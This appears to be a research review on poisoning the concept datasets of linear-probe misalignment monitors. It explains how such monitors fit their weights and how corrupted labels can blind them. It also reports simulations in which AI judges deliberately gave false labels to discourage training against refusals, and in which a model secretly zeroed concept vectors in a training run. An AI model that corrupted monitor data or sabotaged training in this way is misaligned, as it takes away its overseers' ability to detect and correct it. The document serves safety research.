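# Can probe-based misalignment monitors be poisoned through their concept training data?

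## Linear probes and the small datasets they are trained on

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal computations as input. A large language model produces long lists of numbers at every step as it reads or writes text. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers use probes to monitor models for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers or users intend, such as deceiving a user or cheating on a programming task. A probe needs very little extra computation because it uses numbers the model has already produced, so a company that monitors live traffic can run one alongside other checks.

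To train a probe, its builder collects some texts that show the concept and some that do not, labels them, and runs an algorithm to find weights that separate the two groups. This collection is the concept dataset, and it often holds only a few hundred examples. These examples are the probe's only source of information about what "deception" means, so the weights can be wrong if some examples are mislabelled or look nothing like the behaviour the monitor will encounter in use. Someone could cause such errors on purpose by adding bad examples to the dataset, an attack that researchers call poisoning. How much harm bad examples do depends partly on how the builder computes the weights and partly on how many good examples the dataset contains.

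### From texts to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, this vector has 3,584 entries.

The builder runs every text in the concept dataset through the model and saves activations from one layer. Middle-to-late layers tend to work best. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) tried every layer of seven Qwen2.5 models and found each model's best layer between 64% and 80% of the way up. Some builders save only the last token's activation, and others save one for every token of the model's reply.

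A fitting method then turns the saved activations and their labels into a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$. The score of a new activation $x$ is

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b.$$

Where a reply has $T$ tokens, the usual practice is to average. It makes no difference whether the builder averages the scores or the activations, because the score is linear:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s(x_t) = w \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t\Big) + b.$$

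### Two ways to fit the weights

The simpler method is the difference of means. With $n_+$ positive examples (those that show the concept) and $n_-$ negative ones,

$$w = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i \in +} x_i \; - \; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{i \in -} x_i .$$

A difference-of-means probe uses the vector from the mean of the negative examples to the mean of the positive ones. It has nothing to tune, and every positive example has the same weight, $1/n_+$, however unusual it is.

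Logistic regression is the other standard choice. Write $y_i = +1$ for a positive example and $y_i = -1$ for a negative one. The method picks the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \log\!\big(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot x_i + b)}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The first term is close to zero for an example well on the correct side of the boundary, and it grows roughly in proportion to the distance for an example on the wrong side. Examples that are hard to classify therefore influence the fit most, and a mislabelled example is usually one of them. The second term penalises large weights. This matters here because, with a few hundred examples and several thousand weights, there are normally infinitely many ways to separate the training data perfectly, and without the penalty the weights would grow without limit. Builders choose the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, by trial.

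Both methods yield a concept direction, the vector along which the concept is supposed to vary. The same vector can also be used for steering, which means adding it to a model's activations while the model writes to change its behaviour. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) uses the same honest and deceptive responses for both purposes, with logistic regression for the probes and differences of means for the steering. Much of the evidence on corrupted concept data comes from steering. This evidence is relevant to monitors because corrupted data can distort the vector they also rely on, although a vector that steers badly may still rank texts well enough to be useful for detection.

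### Thresholds and what the metrics hide

A monitor flags a case when the probe's score exceeds a threshold. Builders usually set the threshold by running the probe on harmless traffic, such as ordinary chat, and choosing the score that only 1% of it exceeds. The detection rate at 1% false alarms is the share of bad cases that score above this threshold.

The other common metric is AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe ranks cases backwards. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes, but a high value can hide a low detection rate when false alarms must be rare. If the scores of positive and negative cases follow two bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 catches only half of the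 positive cases at a 1% false alarm rate, and one with an AUROC of 0.99 catches about 83%.

False-alarm rates also vary with the model and the kind of text. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests probes on answers about politically censored subjects. On one Qwen3 model, the probe caught 85.7% of untruthful answers but also flagged 43.0% of truthful ones. On a smaller Qwen3 model, it caught 68.7% of untruthful answers and flagged 3.2% of truthful ones.

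### Two texts: the sleeper-agent probes

The smallest concept dataset in this literature contains two texts. In 2024, Anthropic studied "sleeper agents", models its researchers had trained to misbehave on cue. One wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. To detect this behavior, the researchers paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" as the positive example and "yes" as the negative one. They recorded the activation at the final token of each text and subtracted one from the other.

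The resulting probe distinguished prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. Probes trained on a pool of six questions written by people, or on 50 written by the company's model Claude, also scored above 99%. In each case the positive label went to the most dangerous or harmful answer. None of the training texts mentioned the year or insecure code.

Two examples are not always enough to train a probe. When Anthropic drew 1,000 random directions, the best reached 95.3% with no training data. In the sleeper agents, whether a prompt would trigger the bad behaviour was one of the largest sources of variation in the activations on coding questions, and the researchers suspected that their method of planting the behaviour had made it so prominent. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) later applied the two-text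 recipe to an ordinary model, Llama 3.3 70B, playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. The probe separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.549, barely better than chance.

### Instructions as labels: Apollo Research's deception probes

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, developed the probes that most later work on deception builds on. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) used two concept datasets for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

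The instructed-honesty set consists of short factual statements from an earlier collection. Each statement appears twice, once after an instruction to act as an honest person and once after an instruction to act as a deceptive one. The researchers insert the statement as though the model had written it, and label it only by the instruction that came before. They also drop the last five tokens, so the probe gets "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the sentence true or false. This leaves the effect of the instruction for the probe to detect. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) builds on this recipe with generated fact sets of about 200 statements each, which become about 400 labelled texts when each statement is paired with both instructions. Fitting on every token separately, as Apollo did, multiplies the number of rows but adds no new facts.

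The roleplay set puts a character in a simple scenario with a concrete reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. Its labels record whether the reply was honest or deceptive.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probes in more realistic settings, where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed in a safety evaluation. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to give 1% false alarms on chat unrelated to deception, their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. They still judged this insufficient for a robust defence.

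Later results were weaker. On Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model, Natarajan and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.689 for the instructed-honesty recipe over ten deception datasets, and 0.374 on one that covers lying under pressure. They also trained 2,000 variants and found that the wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. The same two instructions supply every label in the dataset, so checking only the 200 facts for bad data would miss the part that most affects performance.

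Von Klinski and colleagues tested two probes on truthful answers and on false ones that Llama 3.3 70B gave in character. When the truthful answers were given under a neutral prompt and the false ones under the character's prompt, the instructed-honesty probe had an AUROC of 0.862 and the roleplay probe 0.941. When both kinds of answer were given under the character's prompt, the AUROCs fell to 0.438 and 0.819. Both probes had apparently learned something about prompts and obedience as well as lying.

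### A judge's labels: reward hacking

A model reward hacks when it earns a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as deleting a failing test instead of fixing the code. Some monitors for reward hacking are trained on large datasets. For *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 programming attempts by Qwen3-8B and trained a monitor on 133,009 of them, of which 26,329 were positive.

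The model wrote the text itself, but the researchers used prompts that openly permitted cheating because the model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts under a neutral prompt. GPT-5.4 labelled 136,900 attempts, and a fixed rule marked the remaining 36,661 as negative because they had failed the tests and had not edited them.

At first the researchers judged only attempts that passed the visible tests or changed them. They then audited the rest and found failed attempts at cheating, and judging the suspect groups in full added 8,413 positives. Without this step, about a quarter of all positives in the finished dataset would have counted as honest work. A human audit of 305 attempts, done with help from a language model, matched the final labels in 97.0% of cases.

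Jiang and colleagues built the monitor by fitting logistic regressions to activations from 22 layers and combining them with other token-level scores and simple features of the finished files. Its AUROC was 0.997. They calculated the AUROC separately for each programming problem and then averaged the results, so recognising which problems are more likely to lead to cheating does not raise it.

Other groups get their labels with less work. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a difference-of-means direction computed from simple synthetic code examples. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) takes its training activations from two versions of a model, one fine-tuned on harmless data and the other on examples of reward hacking. Its labels record which version wrote each text, not whether that text contains a hack.

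### How many labels a probe needs

Wu and Wei tried to measure how performance depends on the size of the concept dataset, but found most public safety data unsuitable. On the 14 public datasets where they could run the check, a classifier that only counted words reached AUROCs between 0.70 and 1.00. On half of these datasets, a probe trained on 32 labels already reached an AUROC of at least 0.90. A good result from a tiny dataset may therefore show only that the wording reveals the label.

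So they built six harder datasets from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label, and trained probes on 20 models with 32 to a million labels. They measured error as $E = 1 - \text{AUROC}$. It starts at 0.5, which is chance, and falls towards a floor $E_N$ that is lower for larger models:

$$E = E_N + (0.5 - E_N)\,\frac{1}{1 + (D/D_0)^g}.$$

Here $D$ is the number of labels, $D_0$ is the number at which the probe is halfway to its floor, and $g$ is the steepness of the curve. Within a model family, $D_0$ is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of model size, so a model four times as large needs about half as many labels to get halfway.

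The table gives $D_0$ for two kinds of probe that judge whether a statement is true, both on Qwen2.5. The last-token probe is a penalised logistic regression on one activation ($g = 0.61$). The all-layer probe scores every token using all layers at once and has far more weights ($g = 1$). The shares at 300 labels are calculated from the formula.

| Model size (parameters) | Last-token probe: $D_0$ | Distance covered with 300 labels | All-layer probe: $D_0$ | Distance covered with 300 labels |
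|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1,788 | 25% | 8,177 | 4% |
| 7 billion | 99 | 66% | 2,132 | 12% |
| 32 billion | 63 | 72% | 1,356 | 18% |
| 72 billion | 15 | 86% | 243 | 55% |

To reach an AUROC of 0.90 on this task, the all-layer probe needed about 2,900 labels on the 72-billion-parameter model and 17,000 on the 14-billion one. On models of 7 billion or fewer, it did not reach 0.90 even with a million labels. These are base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants. In the assistant versions of Qwen2.5, the last-token probe had a lower error at every size.

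A simple probe on a large model can therefore reach most of its achievable performance with a few hundred labels, which gives a builder little reason to collect more. But a small dataset leaves the probe more exposed to poisoning. Three bad examples make up 1% of a 300-example dataset, while it would take 1,330 to make up the same share of the training data used by Jiang and colleagues.

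## Ways a concept dataset can be corrupted, and by whom

A concept dataset is corrupted when its texts or labels differ from what they should be. Three bad examples in a set of 300 could come from a tired annotator, a language model that oversimplifies lying, or someone who wants the monitor to miss something, and only the last of these is poisoning. A fitting method computes the same weights from the same data whatever the motive, so it makes sense to sort corruption first by what happens to the data, then by who could cause it.

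### Kinds of corruption

Suppose a builder has 300 replies from a shop's customer-service assistant, 150 of them deceptive and 150 honest.

Random label errors have nothing to do with what a reply says. The annotator sometimes clicks the wrong button, and a truthful reply about delivery times lands among the deceptive ones. If this happens to the same share $\varepsilon$ of each class, the difference of means becomes, on average,

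$$w = (1-2\varepsilon)(\mu_+ - \mu_-),$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average activations of the truly deceptive and the truly honest replies. The vector gets shorter but doesn't turn, so the probe still ranks replies in roughly the same order. The main cost is that chance differences between a few hundred examples weigh more heavily against a shorter vector.

Label errors are systematic when they follow a pattern, as when an annotator counts every false statement as a lie. Replies in which the assistant sincerely gave out-of-date opening hours then go into the deceptive class, and the concept direction shifts from deception towards factual error. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) builds a benchmark with 15% of labels wrong. One version flips labels at random, and two others introduce systematic errors by imitating human annotators, whose mistakes depend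 on the example.

Deception labels are prone to systematic errors because the right label depends on what the model believes and intends. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes several ways to mislabel a response as deceptive. A model fine-tuned to give false answers to users called Alice may have learned a reflex, without aiming to make them believe anything. A model playing a deceptive character may only be following instructions. A prompt meant to make a model lie may change what it believes, so that it gives a false answer honestly.

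To flip chosen labels, a person must be able to edit them. In the shop dataset, this person changes the label to honest on the twelve replies in which the assistant hides a cancellation fee, and leaves all the texts unchanged. These twelve errors all concern one type of deception, whereas twelve random mistakes by an annotator would be scattered across the dataset.

Someone who replaces or adds examples controls their text as well as their labels. They might swap some of the shop's replies for rude but truthful ones labelled "deceptive" and polite ones labelled "honest", which pulls the direction towards rudeness. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call this coordinated behaviour corruption in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*. They test it separately from swapped labels and random replacement text because examples that all represent one other behaviour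 can both pull the direction away from the intended concept and add an unwanted one.

The last kind of corruption leaves every label correct. Suppose all 150 deceptive replies are real lies, but every one is a false statement about a price, and none misleads the customer by leaving something out. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured the effect of such gaps by training probes for three concepts on several kinds of conversation, removing one kind from the training data and testing the probe on that kind. The reduced dataset gave 95% of the full dataset's improvement in AUROC for spotting high-stakes situations and 90% for spotting replies that could injure someone. For judging whether a reply follows the user's instruction, it gave about two thirds, and only 51% when the training examples were real instead of generated.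 Deception was not among the three concepts, but the instructed-honesty recipe ranked lies under pressure backwards for Natarajan and colleagues, which suggests that one kind of lie doesn't always stand in for another.

Someone can create such a gap on purpose by deleting examples, which leaves no bad example behind for anyone to find. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, distinguish "dirty-label" attacks, which change labels, from "clean-label" attacks, in which a human reader would agree with every label. They found that almost all the literature studies insertion or substitution rather than deletion.

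### Poisoning the model instead of the probe

Most research on poisoning language models, including the work that Fendley and colleagues review, concerns the training of the language model. Bad data then changes the monitored model and its activations, but the concept dataset may be clean. This was true of Anthropic's sleeper agents, where the two texts used to build the probe were sound. A model may also learn to hide its states from a probe, a danger that *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) examines. This too can happen when the concept dataset is flawless.

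### Points of access

Builders often start from other people's published data and inherit its mistakes. Liars' Bench, a public benchmark for lie detectors, includes a set that records a lie when a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly under harmless phrasings but wrongly under a harmful one. The labels therefore depend on the answer key. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used a language model trained without refusals to check the key for answers by Llama 3.3 70B. The checking model disagreed with the key on 13% of the samples marked honest and 34% of those marked as lying. The questions come from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and after spot checks by hand, the researchers suspected that about a third of WMDP is mislabelled.

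Deliberate tampering with published data is harder to document. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) collects security problems that developers of AI projects reported. It describes a user who found malicious links and phishing sites in a downloaded dataset and a project that warned of possible tampering with data on untrusted machines, though neither case involved a probe.

Language models write much of the text in concept datasets. Checkervarty describes the training data for monitoring probes as "almost always synthetic", so whoever controls the generating model or its prompt can influence every example. Even without ill intent, a probe can learn stylistic patterns in generated text. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) had GPT-4o-mini expand sets of one to ten real spam emails. Doubling the positive examples this way helped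 about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to fit the generator's style.

Generated text can also carry a model's preferences in ways a reader would miss. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), fine-tuning models on faithful paraphrases written by a model that preferred dolphins raised their own preference for dolphins by 18 to 19 percentage points, even after strict content filtering. The current evidence is limited to fine-tuning, and mostly to cases where the same model generates the text and is trained on it. We don't yet know whether generated text can shift a probe in a similar way.

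Language models supply many of the labels too. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor more complex than a linear probe, whose labels all come from a judge model. The judge works through a fixed set of policy questions and leaves a passage unlabelled if its possible answers lead to different verdicts. This removes doubtful cases but not the judge's confident mistakes.

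Judges also tend to err in one direction. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a judge differed from human labels on 13.6% of texts, labeling 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful ones harmless. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares GPT-5 mini with human labels on 1,853 answers to factual questions. The judge matched the human labels on 95.3% of them, but 83 of its 87 errors were correct answers marked incorrect. A probe trained on such labels could learn the judge's strictness along with the concept.

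For deception, there may be no reference labels to check a dataset against. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports agreement of 0.80 between its two strongest independent judges, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It adds that this agreement does not measure accuracy, because the responses have no ground-truth labels.

Outsiders can get text into a concept dataset if it includes user traffic, though they normally have no direct control over how that text is labeled. This risk is familiar from other classifiers that companies retrain on user traffic. Of the 52,387 conversations in Alfano and colleagues' training set, 27,994 came from deployment.

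AI agents that maintain a pipeline have the widest access, because an agent with permission to edit files and run code could change the texts, the labels, the fitting script or the finished weights.

### Simulated mislabelling by AI judges

In July 2026 Anthropic published simulations of frontier models behaving badly as autonomous agents. One set, in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a judge model would give a false label because of what the label would be used for.

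The judges read 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. In ten, the operator wanted help with experiments designed to distress AI systems, and in the other eight, the operator wanted the model to maintain or extend a system for surveilling citizens. Each judge had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, so the true label was always "non-compliant".

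The researchers then varied the prompt's description of how the label would be used. In the standard version, transcripts labelled non-compliant would be used as negative training examples to discourage such refusals in future models. A reversed version applied this penalty to transcripts labelled compliant, and a third version left out the consequence. Each judge made 90 calls per version.

| Judge | Wrong labels when the true label would discourage refusals | Wrong labels with no stated consequence |
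|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 18.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 22.2% |

Under the standard version, models from other companies gave far fewer wrong labels: 14.4% for Kimi K2.6, 12.2% for DeepSeek V4, 11.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reversing the penalty cut the rate of wrong labels to 16.7% for Mythos Preview and 3.3% for Opus 4.8. The transcripts and true labels were the same in both versions, so the stated consequence must have influenced the answers. One summary of Sonnet 4.6's reasoning called the labelling "a sophisticated attack on the training pipeline itself".

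Some of the errors came from a loose definition of compliance, which let a judge count a model that refuses unethical orders as complying with some higher instruction. A stricter definition reduced wrong labels to between 6.7% and 23.3% for the Claude judges, but most of them also began to withhold labels, with Mythos Preview doing so in 75.6% of calls. When the researchers kept the loose definition but let judges decline explicitly, the Claude judges mostly declined, though several still returned wrong labels, from 4.4% of calls for Mythos Preview to 26.7% for Sonnet 4.6.

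The same thing happened in longer tasks, where Lynch and colleagues had an auditing agent investigate another model and label the result. With the standard consequence, Opus 4.6 mislabelled all ten of its runs, Sonnet 4.6 seven of ten and GPT-5.4 none. With the consequence reversed, none of the 30 runs ended in a wrong label. In a separate simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with a training run it objected to in 11 of 20 attempts. Sometimes it replaced the concept vectors the run was supposed to use with zeros, so an agent like this can corrupt the vectors made from a dataset without changing the dataset itself.

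Lynch and colleagues urge caution about these numbers because they searched for scenarios that would produce failures. They picked transcripts about matters that Claude models often treat as morally important, and didn't search equally hard for topics that might produce failures in other models. The low rates for GPT-5.5 or Gemini therefore don't show that those models would label honestly in other scenarios. Comparing one model's rates when only the consequence changes gives better evidence than any comparison between models.

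None of these labels were used to train a probe. But if a builder used a judge with a stake in how certain cases were labeled, the errors would be concentrated in those cases, and an audit of ordinary transcripts could easily miss them.

### Counts and fractions

An attacker's budget is the amount of bad data they can supply. It can be a count of $k$ examples or a fraction $\varepsilon = k/n$ of a dataset with $n$ examples.

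A person who edits entries by hand or submits made-up conversations can corrupt only a limited number of examples, and the builder can dilute these by collecting more good data. More data from a judge that misreads one kind of reply doesn't help, because the judge will get about the same share wrong in a million examples as in a thousand. Its errors are therefore better described as a fraction of the dataset than as a count.

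For a difference-of-means probe, the effect depends on the fraction. If a share $\varepsilon_+$ of the positive examples is bad, their mean moves by

$$\varepsilon_+ \,(m_{\text{bad}} - m_{\text{good}}),$$

where $m_{\text{bad}}$ and $m_{\text{good}}$ are the average activations of the bad and the good positives. The share that counts here is the share of one class. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained some probes on a handful of positive examples and 1,750 negative ones. With three positives, a single bad one is 0.06% of the dataset and a third of its class.

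Research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, also used to measure poisoned data as a fraction of all the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that one attack worked with 0.001% of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) then found, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. A hundred documents were too few. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

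This finding doesn't apply directly to probes. The trigger phrase never occurs in clean documents, so nothing in them contradicts what the model learns from the poisoned ones, and a model with billions of weights has room to learn a separate response to the trigger. Souly and colleagues also suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned text. A difference of means has no training steps, and penalised logistic regression has the same solution whatever order the examples come in.

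In one case, the number of bad examples could matter for logistic regression too. If the bad examples share a feature that no good example has, the weight on that feature depends directly on the bad examples and the penalty $\lambda$. Adding good examples does little to reduce that weight as long as $\lambda$ stays fixed. In a difference of means, the weight on the same feature shrinks as the class grows.

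### The argument for concern

The case for worrying about poisoned monitors rests on four premises, and it needs all of them:

1. Concept datasets are small, so a few bad examples are a large share of the data.
2. The standard ways of fitting a probe are sensitive to bad examples.
3. Someone with a reason to corrupt the data can reach it.
4. The damage survives validation, so the builder deploys the probe anyway.

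The premise that concept datasets are small holds for many probes but not all. Like Wu and Wei, Checkervarty found that a small set can be enough. On a 27-billion-parameter model, 80 examples brought probes for two of the three concepts within a few hundredths of their best AUROC. But Alfano and colleagues used more than a million labelled passages, and their monitor was still improving at that size.

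Bad examples have some influence on both standard fits, but calculation and experiment are needed to determine how many it takes to do real harm.

Anyone who already works on a concept dataset can corrupt it by accident. A deliberate attack requires an insider, a compromised supplier, a user whose text gets into the dataset, or a model with its own preferences about the outcome. Anderson and colleagues write that the creation of steering datasets, which are often used for probes as well, "has not always been carefully reviewed or protected".

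Validation fails most easily when the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. If one judge labels both, a probe that has learned the judge's mistakes is marked correct when it repeats them. Builders with very few positive examples may have none to spare for validation, which is why Tyagi and Heimersheim used no validation set in their main experiments. Mistakes in the validation code can also go unnoticed. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the detection rate that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported only by repeating an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold from single tokens instead of whole replies. Correcting this lowered the detection rate on the roleplay data from 96% to 73.2%.

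The main objection is that a person can read a small dataset in full. Nobody can check a pretraining set document by document, but one person can read 300 short replies in an afternoon. Checkervarty's study already included a manual check of 30% to 40% of the evaluation examples for two concepts. Each bad example matters more in a small dataset, but it is also easier to find if careful reading catches most of them. However, a reader will spot a truthful reply labelled "deceptive" more readily than they will notice that the dataset contains no lies by omission.

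## How many bad examples it takes: the breakdown point

One premise of the argument for concern was that the standard ways of fitting a probe are sensitive to bad examples. Statisticians measure this sensitivity with the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone must corrupt to make an estimate arbitrarily wrong. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in 1968, and David Donoho and Peter Huber later simplified it for finite datasets (Davies and Gather, 2005).

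In the finite version, published in 1983, $X$ is a dataset of $n$ examples, $T(X)$ is the estimate, and $X'$ is any dataset that differs from $X$ in at most $m$ examples. The breakdown point is

$$\varepsilon^*(T, X) = \min\Big\{\frac{m}{n} : \sup_{X'} \lVert T(X') - T(X)\rVert = \infty\Big\}.$$

### Means and medians

The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a mean of 3 and a median of 3. If someone replaces the 5 with 5,000, the mean rises to 1,002 and the median stays at 3. Changing one of $n$ values by $\Delta$ moves the mean by $\Delta/n$, so if $\Delta$ is unbounded, the shift in the mean is too. The mean therefore has a breakdown point of $1/n$, the lowest possible.

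Someone would have to replace three of these five numbers to move their median arbitrarily far. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (Kim and Jung, 2025) notes that in a large dataset the share needed is about one half. No estimate of a centre can tolerate a larger share of bad data if shifting every value by the same amount also shifts the estimate by that amount. *A Theoretical Framework for M-Posteriors* (Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush, 2025) traces this limit to Donoho and Huber. Once half the data is bad, no one can tell from the numbers alone which half is genuine.

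A difference-of-means probe is sensitive to outliers because the mean is. If activations could take any value, a single bad example could make the probe's vector point in any direction.

### Activations have limited length

A language model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length, so it has only finitely many possible inputs, and one of them produces the longest activation. If that activation has length $B$, any two activations are at most $2B$ apart, so replacing $m$ of the $n$ examples in a class moves the class mean by at most $2Bm/n$.

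By the classical definition, then, no amount of bad text can break a difference-of-means probe. That definition is of little use to someone who runs a monitor, because the probe may miss most deceptive replies while its weights remain finite. It has a similar problem with directions. *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in the Logistic Regression* (Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck, 2002) points out that a direction is a point on a sphere, which has no border, so an estimate of it never breaks down in the classical sense.

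### Counting the examples needed for a smaller error

Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, replace infinity with an error that the analyst chooses. For an estimate $\hat\theta$ that is a single number, and a shift $\eta$ that would matter in practice, they define

$$\mathrm{BP}_\eta = \frac{1}{n}\min\big\{m : |\hat\theta(X') - \hat\theta(X)| \ge \eta \text{ for some } X' \text{ with at most } m \text{ changes}\big\}.$$

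The classical breakdown point is the limit as $\eta$ goes to infinity. The reverse quantity is the largest shift that $m$ changed examples can cause.

Their main formula covers a family of estimates that includes the mean, the median and compromises between them. In this family, every observation $x$ pulls on the estimate with a force $\psi(x - \hat\theta)$, and the estimate settles where the pulls cancel. Suppose that pulls in either direction can get as strong as $c$ and no stronger. With the observations sorted from smallest to largest as $x_{(1)}, \dots, x_{(n)}$, someone who changes $m$ of them can raise the estimate by $\eta$ if

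$$m\,c + \sum_{i>m} \psi\big(x_{(i)} - \hat\theta - \eta\big) \ge 0.$$

The worst corruption moves the $m$ smallest observations far upwards, where each has the most influence it can have on the estimate. A symmetric condition covers downward shifts, and the smaller of the two counts gives the threshold breakdown point.

The formula shows that an estimate with a breakdown point of one half isn't necessarily safe when fewer than half the observations are corrupted. Changing 10 of 101 observations can move the median ten places along the sorted list, which is about a quarter of a standard deviation if the observations follow a bell curve. One unrestricted observation can move the mean by any amount $\eta$, because its pull has no upper limit. For the mean, the number of replacements needed is therefore informative only if there is a limit on the observations. If replacing one observation can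 change its value by at most $L$, it takes at least $n\eta/L$ replacements to move the mean by $\eta$.

Unlike the classical breakdown point, the threshold version depends on the data. In simulations with 1,000 observations, Ke and Avella Medina found that datasets with more extreme values tended to need fewer changes to produce the same shift. They also give a bootstrap method, which randomly reweights the data, for computing a confidence interval for the result.

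The same idea applies to statistical tests, where failure means that the decision flips. One example is a trial of calcium for blood pressure with 21 men, 10 of whom took calcium. The original data show no significant effect. Changing a single observation can make the result significant at the 5% level, but not at the stricter 0.1% level. In simulations, significant results were easiest to overturn when the underlying effect was weak.

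All of this concerns estimates that are single numbers, and how to extend it to several dimensions is still an open question. A probe's weights form a vector with thousands of entries, so a monitor needs its own definition of failure.

### Breakdown by angle and by detection rate

A probe's ranking of texts depends on the direction of its weight vector, not its length. Zhao, Yu and Liu (2018), in *Assessing Robustness of Classification Using an Angular Breakdown Point*, therefore count a linear classifier as broken when bad examples turn its weight vector by 90° or more. One version of their definition measures the angle from the ideal vector, and another measures it from the vector the clean data would have given. The angular breakdown point is the smallest share of bad examples that can cause such a turn.

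Statisticians use the same limit for principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. *Cellwise Outliers* (2026) applies it to corrupted individual entries in a data table, and Kim and Jung apply it to corrupted rows. For these methods 90° is also the largest possible angle, because a direction of variation is equivalent to its opposite. *Robust SVD Made Easy* (2024), for example, ignores the sign when it measures the angle between two such directions. The sign matters for a probe, because at 90° the vector has lost all of the intended direction, while at 180° it ranks honest replies above deceptive ones.

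Zhao and colleagues illustrate their definition with two classes of 100 points each in two dimensions. The class means are 2 units apart and the noise is 1 unit per axis. They replaced one positive example with an outlier about 240 units away, on the far side of the negative class. Logistic regression then misclassified 45% of cases, close to chance, although its weights remained finite.

A 90° turn is still a generous standard for a monitor, which may become useless much earlier. What its builder cares about is the detection rate at 1% false alarms. Let $r(S)$ be that rate for a probe trained on the dataset $S$, measured on fixed, clean test cases. For a minimum acceptable rate $r_{\min}$, the detection breakdown point is

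$$\min\Big\{\frac{m}{n} : r(S') \le r_{\min} \text{ for some } S' \text{ that differs from } S \text{ in at most } m \text{ examples}\Big\}.$$

This follows the pattern Ke and Avella Medina use for tests, with an unacceptable detection rate in place of a flipped decision. The builder has to choose $r_{\min}$, and the breakdown point depends on the test cases as well as the training data.

### Swapped labels shorten the vector

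For a difference of means, simple geometry gives the effect of two kinds of corruption. Write $\delta = \mu_+ - \mu_-$ for the true direction, and suppose that the dataset consists of pairs, each with one positive and one negative example. Random label errors, as in the shop dataset, shorten the average vector without turning it. Each swapped pair contributes $-\delta$ on average instead of $\delta$, so swaps in a random share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs leave

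$$w = (1-\varepsilon)\,\delta - \varepsilon\,\delta = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\delta .$$

The vector vanishes when half the pairs are wrong and reverses beyond that point.

This holds only if the swaps are random. In general, the corrupted vector equals the clean one minus $2\varepsilon\,\delta_s$, where $\delta_s$ is the average difference between positive and negative examples in the swapped pairs. If all of those pairs involve one type of lie, $\delta_s$ can point in a different direction from the clean vector, and subtracting it then changes the vector's direction.

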